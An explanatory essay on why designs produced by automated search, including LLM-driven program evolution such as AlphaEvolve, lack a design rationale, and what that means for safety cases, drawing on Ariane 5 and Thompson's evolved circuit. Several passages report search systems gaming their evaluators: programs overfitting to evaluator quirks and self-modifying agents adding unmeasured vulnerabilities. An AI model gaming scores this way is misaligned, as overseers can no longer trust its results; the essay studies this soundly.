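# Why designs found by search lack a design rationale, and what that means for safety arguments

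## What a design rationale is, and how search produces a design without one

A design rationale records the reasons for a design decision, including what the chosen part is for, what it assumes about its surroundings, and which alternatives the designers rejected and why. Structured methods for keeping such records go back to 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed a notation that splits a design debate into issues, positions on each issue, and arguments for or against each position. Most engineering teams record their reasons less formally, in design documents, meeting notes and code comments. Later engineers use these records to maintain, change or reuse a design, and to argue that a system is safe.

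Some designs have no such record because nobody reasoned their way to them. In an automatic search, a computer generates many candidate designs, scores each one and keeps the best. The result is called a searched design. In a hand-designed system, by contrast, engineers chose the parts for reasons they stated or could have stated. Searched designs are already in use. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a search found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that had by then run in production for over a year, recovering on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean described a circuit from the same system as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the company's next generation of AI chips. An engineer arguing for the safety of such a design would want to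 know what each part is for, but nobody has written that down when the search selects the design.

### One timeout, two records

Suppose a machine has a main sensor and a backup. A control program requests a reading from the main sensor over a network. If no reply arrives within 200 milliseconds (ms), the program treats the sensor as failed and switches to the backup. The 200 ms limit is called a timeout, and someone or some process had to set it.

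Suppose an engineer chose the 200 ms timeout. The machine must be running on the backup within 500 ms of an unanswered request, and the switch takes 250 ms, so the timeout can be at most 250 ms. The engineer timed the sensor's replies over the wired network for a week, and the slowest took 120 ms. With a shorter timeout, the machine would treat a healthy sensor as dead. The timeout *t*, in milliseconds, must therefore satisfy 120 < *t* ≤ 250, and 200 leaves some room on both sides.

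Now suppose a search chose it. The search tries many values. For each one, a program called the evaluator simulates thousands of requests, some to a dead sensor, and computes a score that goes up with faster switching and down with more false alarms. The value with the highest score is 200 ms.

| | Engineer's record | Search's record |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | On the backup within 500 ms of an unanswered request | None attached to this value |
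| Rejected alternatives | 100 ms: shorter than the slowest healthy reply. 300 ms: too little time left for the switch | Other values, each with a lower score |
| Assumption | Replies cross the wired network in 120 ms or less | None written down |
| Evidence | A week of measured reply times | 200 ms scored highest in the simulation |

The two machines behave identically, at least until something changes. Suppose the owner replaces the cable with a wireless link, and the slowest healthy reply now takes 300 ms. The engineer's condition becomes 300 < *t* ≤ 250, which no number satisfies. Anyone who reads the engineer's record can see that adjusting the timeout will not help and that the machine needs a faster link or a faster switch. Nothing in the search's record would lead the owner to check the timeout. (Software that relied on an unexamined, outdated assumption also destroyed the first Ariane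 5 rocket, in 1996.) If the owner runs the search again with slower replies, it will still return a winner, since some candidate always scores highest. The search would show that no candidate is acceptable only if its evaluator failed every candidate that exceeds the 500 ms limit or cuts off healthy replies.

The 500 ms limit belongs to the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, by testing, analysis or proof. For example, a tester might unplug the sensor and time the switch. Traceability means documented links between each requirement and the parts that meet it, in both directions. Without a link from the timeout back to its requirement, a programmer might raise the timeout to 300 ms to reduce false alarms and never learn that a requirement depended on it. In code review, someone other than the author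 reads and questions a program change before the team accepts it, and would ask why the timeout is 200 ms.

A safety case brings this material together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The environment includes the system's operating conditions, meaning the inputs and surroundings in which engineers expect it to work. Here those conditions include the wired network and its 120 ms replies, so a safety case for the machine on a cable does not cover its use on a wireless link.

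### The search loop

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) divides the search loop into two components. A generator makes new candidates by altering some of the better designs found so far. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the candidates. The search keeps the high scorers, passes them back to the generator and repeats until time or money runs out.

The oldest form of the loop imitates biological evolution. A computer randomly mutates the candidates, which are circuits, body shapes or robot controllers. Adrian Thompson evolved a working circuit this way in the 1990s. Only the score steers such a search, and a design can score well without doing what the experimenter wanted. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, recounts how Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk by rewarding forward motion. The early runs produced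 tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over. Lehman argues more generally that people use a great deal of background knowledge to judge whether a solution is acceptable, and that nobody has a procedure for putting all of it into a score. An engineer setting a timeout might know that the network slows down every night during backups, but the score reflects that only if somebody built it into the evaluator.

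The same loop can search over programs. Genetic programming, which mutates and recombines pieces of code, is decades old, and *CliffSearch* (2026) identifies it as the source of the idea that a computer can discover procedures people would otherwise have to write. But random edits are a weak way to improve code, because most of them break it.

LLM-driven program evolution replaces the random edits with rewrites by a large language model (LLM), which is trained on huge amounts of text and code. An evaluator's scores determine which versions are kept. According to *Infinity Machine* (2026), FunSearch evolved short Python functions, AlphaEvolve extended the method to whole files, and in newer systems an AI agent can spend an hour on a single proposal. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes one turn of AlphaEvolve's loop. A programmer supplies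 instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system then draws earlier programs and prompts from its database and gives them to language models, which write modified code. It compiles, scores and ranks the new code, and only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database. The ranking also preserves some variety, for instance in program length, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

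None of these steps requires a reason. A candidate survives because of its score, and sometimes because it differs from the others, regardless of what explains the score.

A search does leave a record, however. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) use the term "search trace" for everything such a system writes out: the programs, their scores, the error messages, the prompts, and which program descended from which. They collected traces from 121 runs, with 10,672 distinct programs. The most common type of edit was tuning numeric constants, so values like timeouts are typical of what these searches change.

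The trace does not record why a score rose. Pelleriti and colleagues list several possibilities: the search may have found a new algorithm, retuned an old one, recombined ideas the language model already had, or fitted the program to quirks of the evaluator. When they rescored programs from programming contests on tests that the search had never used, they found that two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a system's public score had gone up while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. The 200 ms timeout might likewise have won because it suits the machine, or because the simulated network happened to produce no reply slower than 190 ms. The log entry would be the same in either case. To tell such cases apart, Pelleriti and colleagues had to run new experiments on the saved programs, such as changing constants or deleting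 components.

### The argument in three steps

1. Safety arguments use the reasons for a system's parts and the assumptions behind those reasons.
2. A search selects designs by their scores and records no such reasons.
3. So for a searched design, somebody has to supply those steps of the argument in another way, or the argument has to do without them.

The lack of a design rationale limits what people can argue about a searched design. It does not imply that the design is more dangerous, since the two timeouts above are the same number. How much the limit matters depends on how much a given argument relies on reasons for the design's parts. Unplugging the sensor a thousand times tests either machine equally well, but a claim that the results will still hold next year on a different network is harder to support for the searched machine, because it relies more on those reasons.

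The claim that search records no reasons also needs qualification, because people do give reasons for the task as a whole. A user of AlphaEvolve has to write a problem statement in ordinary language and supply an evaluator, which Google Cloud describes as one "that you define". This can take serious intellectual work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead the system to valid solutions. So somebody can usually say why the program exists and what counts as doing well, but those reasons don't explain why the program contains a particular part or value.

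Language models complicate this further, because they write code that people can read. Google DeepMind lists interpretability, predictability and ease of debugging among the advantages of its data-centre rule. Language models also borrow heavily from human work. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared methods designed by AI agents with a collection of methods designed by people. In the study's classification, 45.3% of the agents' methods matched a human one, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest human one in exactly one module. A part with a human precedent may have a published rationale, but that rationale was for the precedent's setting. If a language model took its 200 ms from web-server code, the original programmer probably chose that number to suit how long visitors would wait, not to suit a sensor.

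In some cases, the missing steps can already be supplied in another way. AlphaEvolve once proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. According to Google DeepMind, the proposal had to pass verification that the modified circuit still functioned correctly. With that check, engineers can trust the arithmetic without a reason for each removed bit. The check requires a complete specification, which the old circuit provided. The timeout has no comparable specification, because its correctness depends on a network that somebody may replace.

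### Clune's essay and its successors

In AI safety, the argument goes back to Jeff Clune's essay *AI-GAs* (2019), which contrasts two routes to general AI, meaning AI about as intelligent as people or more so. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then work out how to combine them. On the automatic route, they build an AI-generating algorithm, which finds the architecture, the learning method and the training environments by itself. Clune thought the automatic route was more likely to get there first and urged more investment in it, but he also called it more dangerous.

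One danger Clune saw in AI-generating algorithms was that people would understand the resulting systems less. He argued that AI is likely safer when people know how to make it piece by piece, basing this on the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create. People who assemble a system from modules would know relatively more about what each module is learning and why, whereas an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce one very large black box. Clune expected that researchers could eventually learn much about such a system, but that this might take years. He thought it most critical to understand very powerful AI around the time it first appears.

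Clune's reservation was that neural networks were already very hard to understand in 2019, even those designed by hand. Larger networks with more interacting pieces may be so hard to understand that any further difficulty added by automatic design makes no difference. Elsewhere in the essay, he notes that the few projects to combine six to thirteen building blocks could not assess what each block contributed, so a team can choose every part deliberately and still not know why the whole works.

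How much the reservation matters depends on what the searched design replaces. If it replaces a large neural network, most of the reasons were already missing, because the network's billions of internal numbers came from training rather than from anyone's decisions. If it replaces a control program in which an engineer could account for every constant, the reservation does not apply, and replacing the program loses the reasons for those constants. Clune was also writing about people's understanding. A written rationale is more modest and can be incomplete or mistaken, but it remains available after its author has left.

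Clune developed the point with two colleagues the following year in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020). They discuss open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without heading for a fixed goal. The difficulty, they argue, is that the designer influences the result only indirectly, setting incentives and starting conditions as a regulator does for an economy, and never specifies the product. They warn that if such a search invents a new architecture of even moderate complexity, understanding it may take "inordinate human effort" with the methods then available.

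*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the resulting versions in an archive. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a standard set of programming tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The paper warns that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic", and that changes which improve a benchmark score may introduce vulnerabilities the benchmark does not measure. The system's safeguards include isolated execution, time limits and the archive, which preserves a traceable lineage of every modification for people to review.

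The fullest treatment so far is *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It uses the definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), under which a system is open-ended if an observer keeps finding its products both novel and learnable. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues worry that such systems evolve beyond the assumptions of their initial design, and they express this as a failure of certification. Let *h*(*A*) be the harm that a product *A* would cause, and *M*ₜ what an observer has learned by time *t*. The estimated risk is the expected harm given that knowledge, *R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ], and a product counts as acceptably safe if *R*ₜ(*A*) ≤ ε for some threshold ε. Certification fails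 when one product passes and a later one exceeds the threshold, so a verdict on early products does not carry over to later ones. A search that has stopped and delivered a single timeout cannot drift in this way, although the network around it can change.

Sheth and colleagues also say that open-ended AI reduces traceability, but they use the word differently from safety engineers, to mean the ability to reconstruct how a product came about. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine provides much of this. If one of its agents contained a 200 ms timeout, a reviewer could find the modification that introduced it and the scores before and after. But the archive would not link the timeout to a requirement, so it would not show whether 300 ms would be safe.

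## What written reasons do for safety in hand-designed systems

Engineers can lose track of reasons in a hand-designed system too. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 37 seconds after its main engine's ignition sequence began. The European and French space agencies appointed an inquiry board, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to a single number conversion that the engineers had knowingly left unprotected.

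### Seven variables and a workload limit

Ariane 5 navigated with an inertial reference system, a unit of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The unit calculated the rocket's orientation and movement and sent them to the main computer, which steered the rocket. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that the main computer could switch to the backup if the active one failed. Their design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

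The software in these units calculated horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. On the June flight the value exceeded 32,767, the largest number such an integer can hold, and the conversion raised an error that no part of the program handled. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit stopped, and about 0.05 seconds later the active unit stopped for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

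The engineers had known that an error of this kind was possible. They had analysed every operation that could raise one and found seven variables at risk. But protecting a variable takes computing time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, so they protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias. The board recovered their reasoning, which was that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

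The conclusion was true for Ariane 4, whose horizontal bias stays well below the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

Commentators disagree about how good the reasoning was. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, hold that the analysis was right for Ariane 4 and that the engineers were entitled to skip a check for something that could not happen. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, calls the decision correct when the engineers made it and wrong once the requirements changed. The board, however, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables, and it concluded that nobody had fully understood which values horizontal bias might take after lift-off. The engineers seem to have been right about Ariane 4, but their reasons were rather weak.

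### Four jobs of a rationale

One purpose of a written rationale is to tell people about assumptions they did not make themselves. Leveson gives an example in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* from the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Sensors in the lander's legs were supposed to detect touchdown, but they also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers understood this, but the software requirements did not describe it, and the software designers did not allow for it. In the most likely account of the loss, the program treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

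A rationale can also record the limits within which a design is valid. The engineer's record for the 200 ms timeout does this with the condition 120 < *t* ≤ 250. The corresponding entry for Ariane would have been that horizontal bias must stay within the range of a 16-bit integer for as long as the routine runs. Lions notes that the inertial unit's specification did not list the restrictions imposed by its implementation. The board wanted to require such a list for every mission-critical device, because it would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. Jézéquel and Meyer would put the limit in the program itself as a precondition, a line of code stating what an input must satisfy before a routine may use it.

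A written rationale helps engineers find what a change may break. On Ariane 5, both the trajectory and the countdown differed from those of earlier models. The horizontal bias calculation was part of an alignment function, which determines before launch which way is down and which way is north. The function assumes the rocket is standing still at a known place, so its output is meaningless after lift-off. The designers of earlier Ariane models nevertheless let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, in case someone halted the countdown in its last few seconds. The crew could then restart the countdown without a normal realignment, which takes 45 minutes or more, and still use a short launch window. They did so once, in 1989.

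Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for "commonality" with Ariane 4. By the board's timings, the function would have switched itself off about ten seconds after it caused the two units to fail. If the engineers had attached the original reason to the function, anyone revising the countdown could have seen that it no longer had a purpose. In Nuseibeh's survey of opinions on the accident, the requirements engineers focused on the fact that the code was running without any traceable requirement behind it. Aviation's certification rules demand such links. Leveson describes a similar unneeded function in the 1999 launch of a Milstar military satellite. The spacecraft's manufacturer had found that a roll-rate filter was unnecessary, but the project left it in place for "consistency". An engineer then entered a wrong constant for that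 filter, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit.

Finally, a rationale gives an outsider something to dispute. Ariane's source code contained no reference to a justification for leaving three variables unprotected. The project partners had agreed on the assumption at several contractual levels, but it was recorded somewhere in a large mass of documents, and the board judged that this hid it from external review, though not deliberately. If the code had stated that horizontal bias is physically limited, a reviewer could have asked what limits it and whether that still holds on a faster rocket, rather than only why the conversion was unprotected.

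The rule that the processor must shut down after an error was open to dispute in the same way. According to Lions, it came from the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a component fails at random, switching to a backup makes sense because the backup is probably healthy. An outsider who saw that argument could have objected that a software design error would affect both units at once.

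Several of the board's 14 recommendations would make these jobs routine. The board told the project to identify all implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents about the values coming from the equipment, and to check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It asked the project to give justification documents the same attention as code and to find better ways of keeping the two consistent. It also wanted reviewers from outside the project to examine the substance of arguments, not merely confirm that checks had been done. ESA announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the programme would act on all the recommendations.

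### The objection from lost and faulty reasons

All this assumes that engineers have reasons for their designs, keep a record of them and get them right. If they often don't, then hand-designed systems seldom had the rationale that designs found by search lack, and the difference between the two looks much less important.

This objection has good support among software engineers. In *A Rational Design Process*, Parnas and Clements (1986) argue that nobody has ever derived a program step by step from its requirements, and that probably nobody ever will. Customers do not know exactly what they want. Many relevant facts emerge only during the work, and some force the designers to backtrack. Designers also arrive with favourite ideas, or reuse software from another project because it is cheaper, as the Ariane engineers did. Parnas and Clements still advise designers to write the documents that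 a rational process would have produced, which they call faking it. They compare this to mathematicians publishing a polished proof instead of the tangled one they found first.

On this view, a tidy rationale may be poor history. A safety argument can still rely on its reasons if they are sound, even if they were not the designer's original motives. If the engineer picked 200 ms out of habit and measured the network afterwards, 120 < *t* ≤ 250 is still true. Reasons that people write after a search might also be usable for this purpose. Parnas and Clements still want designers to record every alternative they considered and rejected, and to explain why they considered it and why they rejected it, so that a maintainer can look up those reasons years later.

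Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, doubts that documents can convey the reasons behind a design. He holds that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads: an understanding of how the program relates to the world, which lets them explain and justify each part and respond sensibly to requests for changes. His chief example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group wrote it and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the full annotated program and extensive written discussion of the design, and could ask the first group for advice. It still proposed several major changes that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. Members of the first group spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later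 took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance, and after about ten years its original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

Naur concludes that a program "dies" when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that reviving the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". A few cases from his own experience and that of colleagues are weak support for such a strong claim. The claim also concerns the programmer's whole understanding of the program, which is more than a design rationale. An owner who wants to know whether a timeout suits a wireless link needs only the 120 ms figure and where it came from. Naur's argument is stronger when engineers must redesign something, because then they must judge which changes fit.

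Safety engineers have met the same problem. *Safety Case Development*, a paper on industrial practice, observes that safety cases often depend on a few key people who know assumptions and justifications behind the design decisions that are missing from the written case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that when nobody has recorded the assumptions, working out what a change affects takes a lot of detective work.

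A written reason can also fail to help because nobody uses it properly. In *Critique of "The Lessons of Ariane"*, Garlington (1997) answers Jézéquel and Meyer's claim that a precondition in the code would probably have saved the rocket by listing what else would have had to go right. The programmers would have had to write the precondition correctly. The reviewers would have had to read the code instead of other documents, pick out this one condition from a great many, and have the expertise to see the problem. They would also have needed Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

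Even the condition itself is hard to get right. Jézéquel and Meyer, both experts, had the accident report when they wrote their sample precondition. Garlington points out that it applies to a number that is already an integer, whereas the conversion that failed started from a floating-point number. It also sets no lower bound, so a large negative value would pass.

### How far the reply carries

At Ariane, however, a reason existed, and the board could recover it and find it faulty. Between 13 June and 19 July 1996, the board learned about the 80% target, the analysis that had singled out seven variables, and the grounds for leaving three of them unprotected. It could compare those grounds with the physics of the new trajectory and say exactly where they failed. Although the reason was wrong, it helped engineers decide what to check next, because they had left two other variables unprotected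 on similar grounds.

Suppose that a search had chosen which variables to protect. Seven variables give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. An evaluator runs each one through simulated Ariane 4 flights and deducts points for overflows and for computing time. If none of the seven variables overflows on those flights, protection only adds computing time, so the winning program protects nothing. After the crash, investigators could still have found the failed conversion as the board did, from telemetry, memory readouts, the code and simulations. But they would have had no claim about horizontal bias to refute, and the 128 scores, all accurate for Ariane 4, would have given them no reason to suspect one remaining variable more than another.

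The reply is limited, though, because the board recovered the reason after the rocket was lost, with the project teams available to explain what they had done. Some of what it learned came from what people told it, roughly as Naur would predict. The official reason for keeping the alignment function was commonality, but the board had to guess at the thinking behind it. It wrote that the decision was "presumably" based on the view that it was unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The reply therefore shows that engineers can check written or remembered reasons, but not that they usually do so in time.

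Recovery becomes much harder once the people have left. In 2000 the American government decided to resume making Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads. By then, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, and their successors had to reconstruct it from historical records and build a new facility. Government auditors found that the responsible agency had kept few records. The effort eventually succeeded, and the new material is at least as good as the old, according to an account published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

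In cases like this, hand design differs from search only in degree. A team that inherits a 30-year-old control program, with no design documents and nobody left who wrote it, knows little more about its constants than a team that got them from a search. Some of those constants may even have come from a kind of search. An engineer who tries five timeouts on a test bench and keeps the one that works is doing by hand what an automatic search does with thousands. If the engineer writes down only "200 works best", the note contains about as much information as a log of scores.

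The difference is larger for systems that engineers are building now, because designers who considered and rejected 100 ms and 300 ms can still write down why, and a project can require them to. Better record-keeping would have preserved the reason for leaving horizontal bias unprotected, and might have brought it to the attention of someone who knew the new trajectory. A team that finds a design by search has no rationale to record until someone works one out.

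## What search leaves behind in place of reasons

When a search ends, the team has the winning design, the evaluator, the scores and, usually, the ancestry of the candidates. If a language model wrote the changes, the team also has prompts and comments. An engineer who has to justify the winning design starts from this material.

### The surviving records

Most of the human reasoning is in the evaluator, which somebody wrote and can usually explain. According to Google DeepMind, users of AlphaEvolve can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity, and add the grades to the scores.

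*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), a paper on searches run by AI agents, includes a script that copies evaluation records from one database to another. Each record holds the names of the agent and the problem, the program's location and full text, whether the program was valid, how long the evaluation took, a combined score, any error message and the raw result. The records have no field for what each part of the program is for or what that part assumes.

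How much of the ancestry survives depends on the system. The archive in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps every version an agent submits. The program database in *ThetaEvolve* (2025) has a maximum size and deletes some programs when it is full, so some of the winner's ancestors may be gone unless the team keeps a separate log.

The discarded versions in a search trace differ from the "rejected alternatives" of a design rationale because no reason is attached to a deletion. The engineer who rejected a 100 ms timeout had a reason not to return to it. In the 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, about 30% of the lines that a typical run added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. For example, one version of a program replaced the constant 0.99992 with 0.99988. Within a few versions 0.99992 was back, and later edits deleted it and restored it again.

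Many details of a winning program are also there only because the model happened to write them in that run. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score, and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times for each. The new programs nearly always worked and typically recovered about three quarters of the original score, but they were almost never the same as the original program.

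Comments in the code come closest to recorded reasons. Google DeepMind published the changes that AlphaEvolve made to a program that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices. One change sets the spread of the program's random starting values. The first comment above it explains that a smaller spread encourages solutions with fewer multiplications, and the second recommends increasing the spread slightly for better exploration. The code multiplies the spread by 0.2, reducing it. The comments may date from different rounds, with a later edit raising an even smaller factor to 0.2, but the finished program doesn't show whether that happened.

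Some newer systems keep more information. In *GigaEvo* (2025), a language model explains each change and the resulting shift in score, and the system stores the explanation with the program. These explanations may be wrong. AgenticEvolve gives its agents a separate file for testing hypotheses, but the evaluator scores only the program.

### One score for many parts

An evaluator scores each candidate as a whole, so the score doesn't show how much each change contributed. Google DeepMind illustrates AlphaEvolve with an example in which a language model proposes two changes at once to an image-classification program. It enlarges the neural network from three blocks to six and switches to a different training method. The model gives a reason for each change, but the evaluator scores a program that contains both. If accuracy rises, the gain might come from either change, or one might have helped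 enough to outweigh harm from the other.

Such bundles are common. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted edits into nine types, such as tuning a constant or removing a component, and 67.4% of the edits belonged to more than one type. One edit that raised the score both deleted the program's entire final phase and retuned several constants. The winning program was also only a few edits removed from the starting program, with a median of four on programming-contest problems and six on mathematical ones. Four or six changes in score are too few for anyone to work out what each part of a program contributes.

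One way to find out what each part of a program contributes is to delete the parts one at a time and score the program again after each deletion. This works well if the parts contribute independently, but it can mislead when they interact.

Suppose a search has produced a controller for a heater that should hold a tank of water at 40 °C. Part A of the program adds 2 degrees to the sensor reading. Part B, further down, subtracts 2 degrees before the program compares the reading with 40. The evaluator starts from 100 points and deducts 10 for every degree the tank is off target.

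| Parts in the program | Tank settles at | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 °C | 100 |
| A only | 38 °C | 80 |
| B only | 42 °C | 80 |
| Neither | 40 °C | 100 |

Deleting either A or B alone lowers the score by 20 points, so an engineer who tests one part at a time will conclude that the controller needs both. But deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so the pair does nothing useful. If the two parts contributed independently, deleting both would lower the score by 40 points. In symbols, with *f* for the score, *f*(A, B) − *f*(B) = 20 and *f*(A, B) − *f*(A) = 20, while *f*(A, B) − *f*(neither) = 0.

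The pair is harmless until somebody changes only one part. Suppose part A belongs to the routine that reads the sensor, and the owner installs a new sensor that comes with its own routine. This removes part A but leaves part B, so the tank now settles at 42 °C. From the deletion tests, the owner would have concluded that part B was necessary.

Deleting parts two at a time would expose this pair, but larger groups can interact too. A program with 30 parts allows 30 single deletions, 435 deletions of two parts, and over a billion (2³⁰) combinations of any size.

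Interactions can also make necessary parts look useless. If a controller contains two identical overheating cut-offs, deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both removes the protection. The score history can mislead in a similar way. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, give the example of a design with two binary settings that scores 1 if both settings are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing 00 to 01 gains nothing, though the search may keep the change by chance. Changing 01 to 11 then raises the score to 1. The whole gain appears in the log under the second change, although the design needs both equally.

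### Thompson's tone detector

Both kinds of interaction can occur in real designs, and a circuit from the 1990s shows how extensive they can be. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search that configured a chip to tell two tones apart. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by loading new settings. It had 64 × 64 cells, each linked to its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

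The input was a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and the output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

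The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. For each string, a computer configured the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. The score increased with the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, the search chose parents by rank, recombined them, and applied an average of 2.7 mutations per string. Each evaluation took five seconds and the whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

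Thompson could explain in some detail why he designed the evaluator as he did. Earlier versions failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a 1, whereas the search needs small rewards for small improvements. The final version contains two calibration constants because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. Without them, a circuit that copied its input to its output received a little credit, and the search got stuck there. The evaluator therefore has a design rationale, including a rejected alternative, but none of the 100 cells has one.

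The best circuit at generation 220 was basically copying the input to the output. By generation 1,100 it held an almost perfect 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone, but 300 generations later the best circuit behaved differently. At generation 2,550 the output waveforms would, in Thompson's words, "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked perfect by generation 3,500, though the last stray spikes disappeared only at around 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000 and analysed the best circuit of that generation.

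To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path through the circuit that led to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a path. A program then picked cells at random, held their outputs at 0 or 1, and kept each change if the circuit performed as well as before. This left 32 cells whose outputs Thompson could not hold constant without making the circuit worse.

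Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. Holding one of these cells constant severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. An engineer working from the circuit diagram alone would have removed them as unused.

The one-at-a-time test also missed some cells that mattered, because fixing a single cell in the top-left corner could lower the score by too little for the equipment to detect. The drop was clear once the program had fixed all the cells of this kind. To check these cells, Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes.

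### Conditions that nobody wrote down

During the search, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5. The circuit has no clock, so its timing depends on physical properties of the cells that change with temperature. (Thompson and Paul Layzell later worked out more of the mechanism.)

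The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. No two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances, so Thompson thought the configuration might fail on another chip of the same model. He tested a milder change by moving the final population to a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance.

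Engineers routinely consider temperature, but Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report stranger dependencies in circuits that Layzell evolved from transistors. Most of these circuits were meant to be oscillators, which produce a regular signal. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency of a typical oscillator by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on the attached oscilloscope as part of their wiring and stopped working when it was disconnected.

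Some of the high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. The evaluator rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise, to give the search somewhere to start. These circuits appear to have picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them. The signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to score well.

Each of these circuits depended on some condition in its surroundings, which the experimenters discovered only when something in the room changed. An engineer's assumptions can be just as wrong, as they were on Ariane 5, but an engineer is unlikely to design an oscillator that depends on a soldering iron without noticing the dependence.

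### Whether selection gives parts a purpose

Many philosophers of biology would object to the claim that designs found by search lack reasons. Nobody designed the heart, yet biologists agree that it is for pumping blood and can explain why. If natural selection can give the heart a purpose, a timeout selected by an evaluator can presumably have one too.

Larry Wright proposed an influential version of this idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) summarises his definition as saying that the function of X is Z if both X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The definition covers both designed and evolved things. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because they remove water, just as hearts exist today because hearts pumped blood in the past. It also separates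 functions from lucky side effects, such as noses holding up glasses, since that is not why people have noses.

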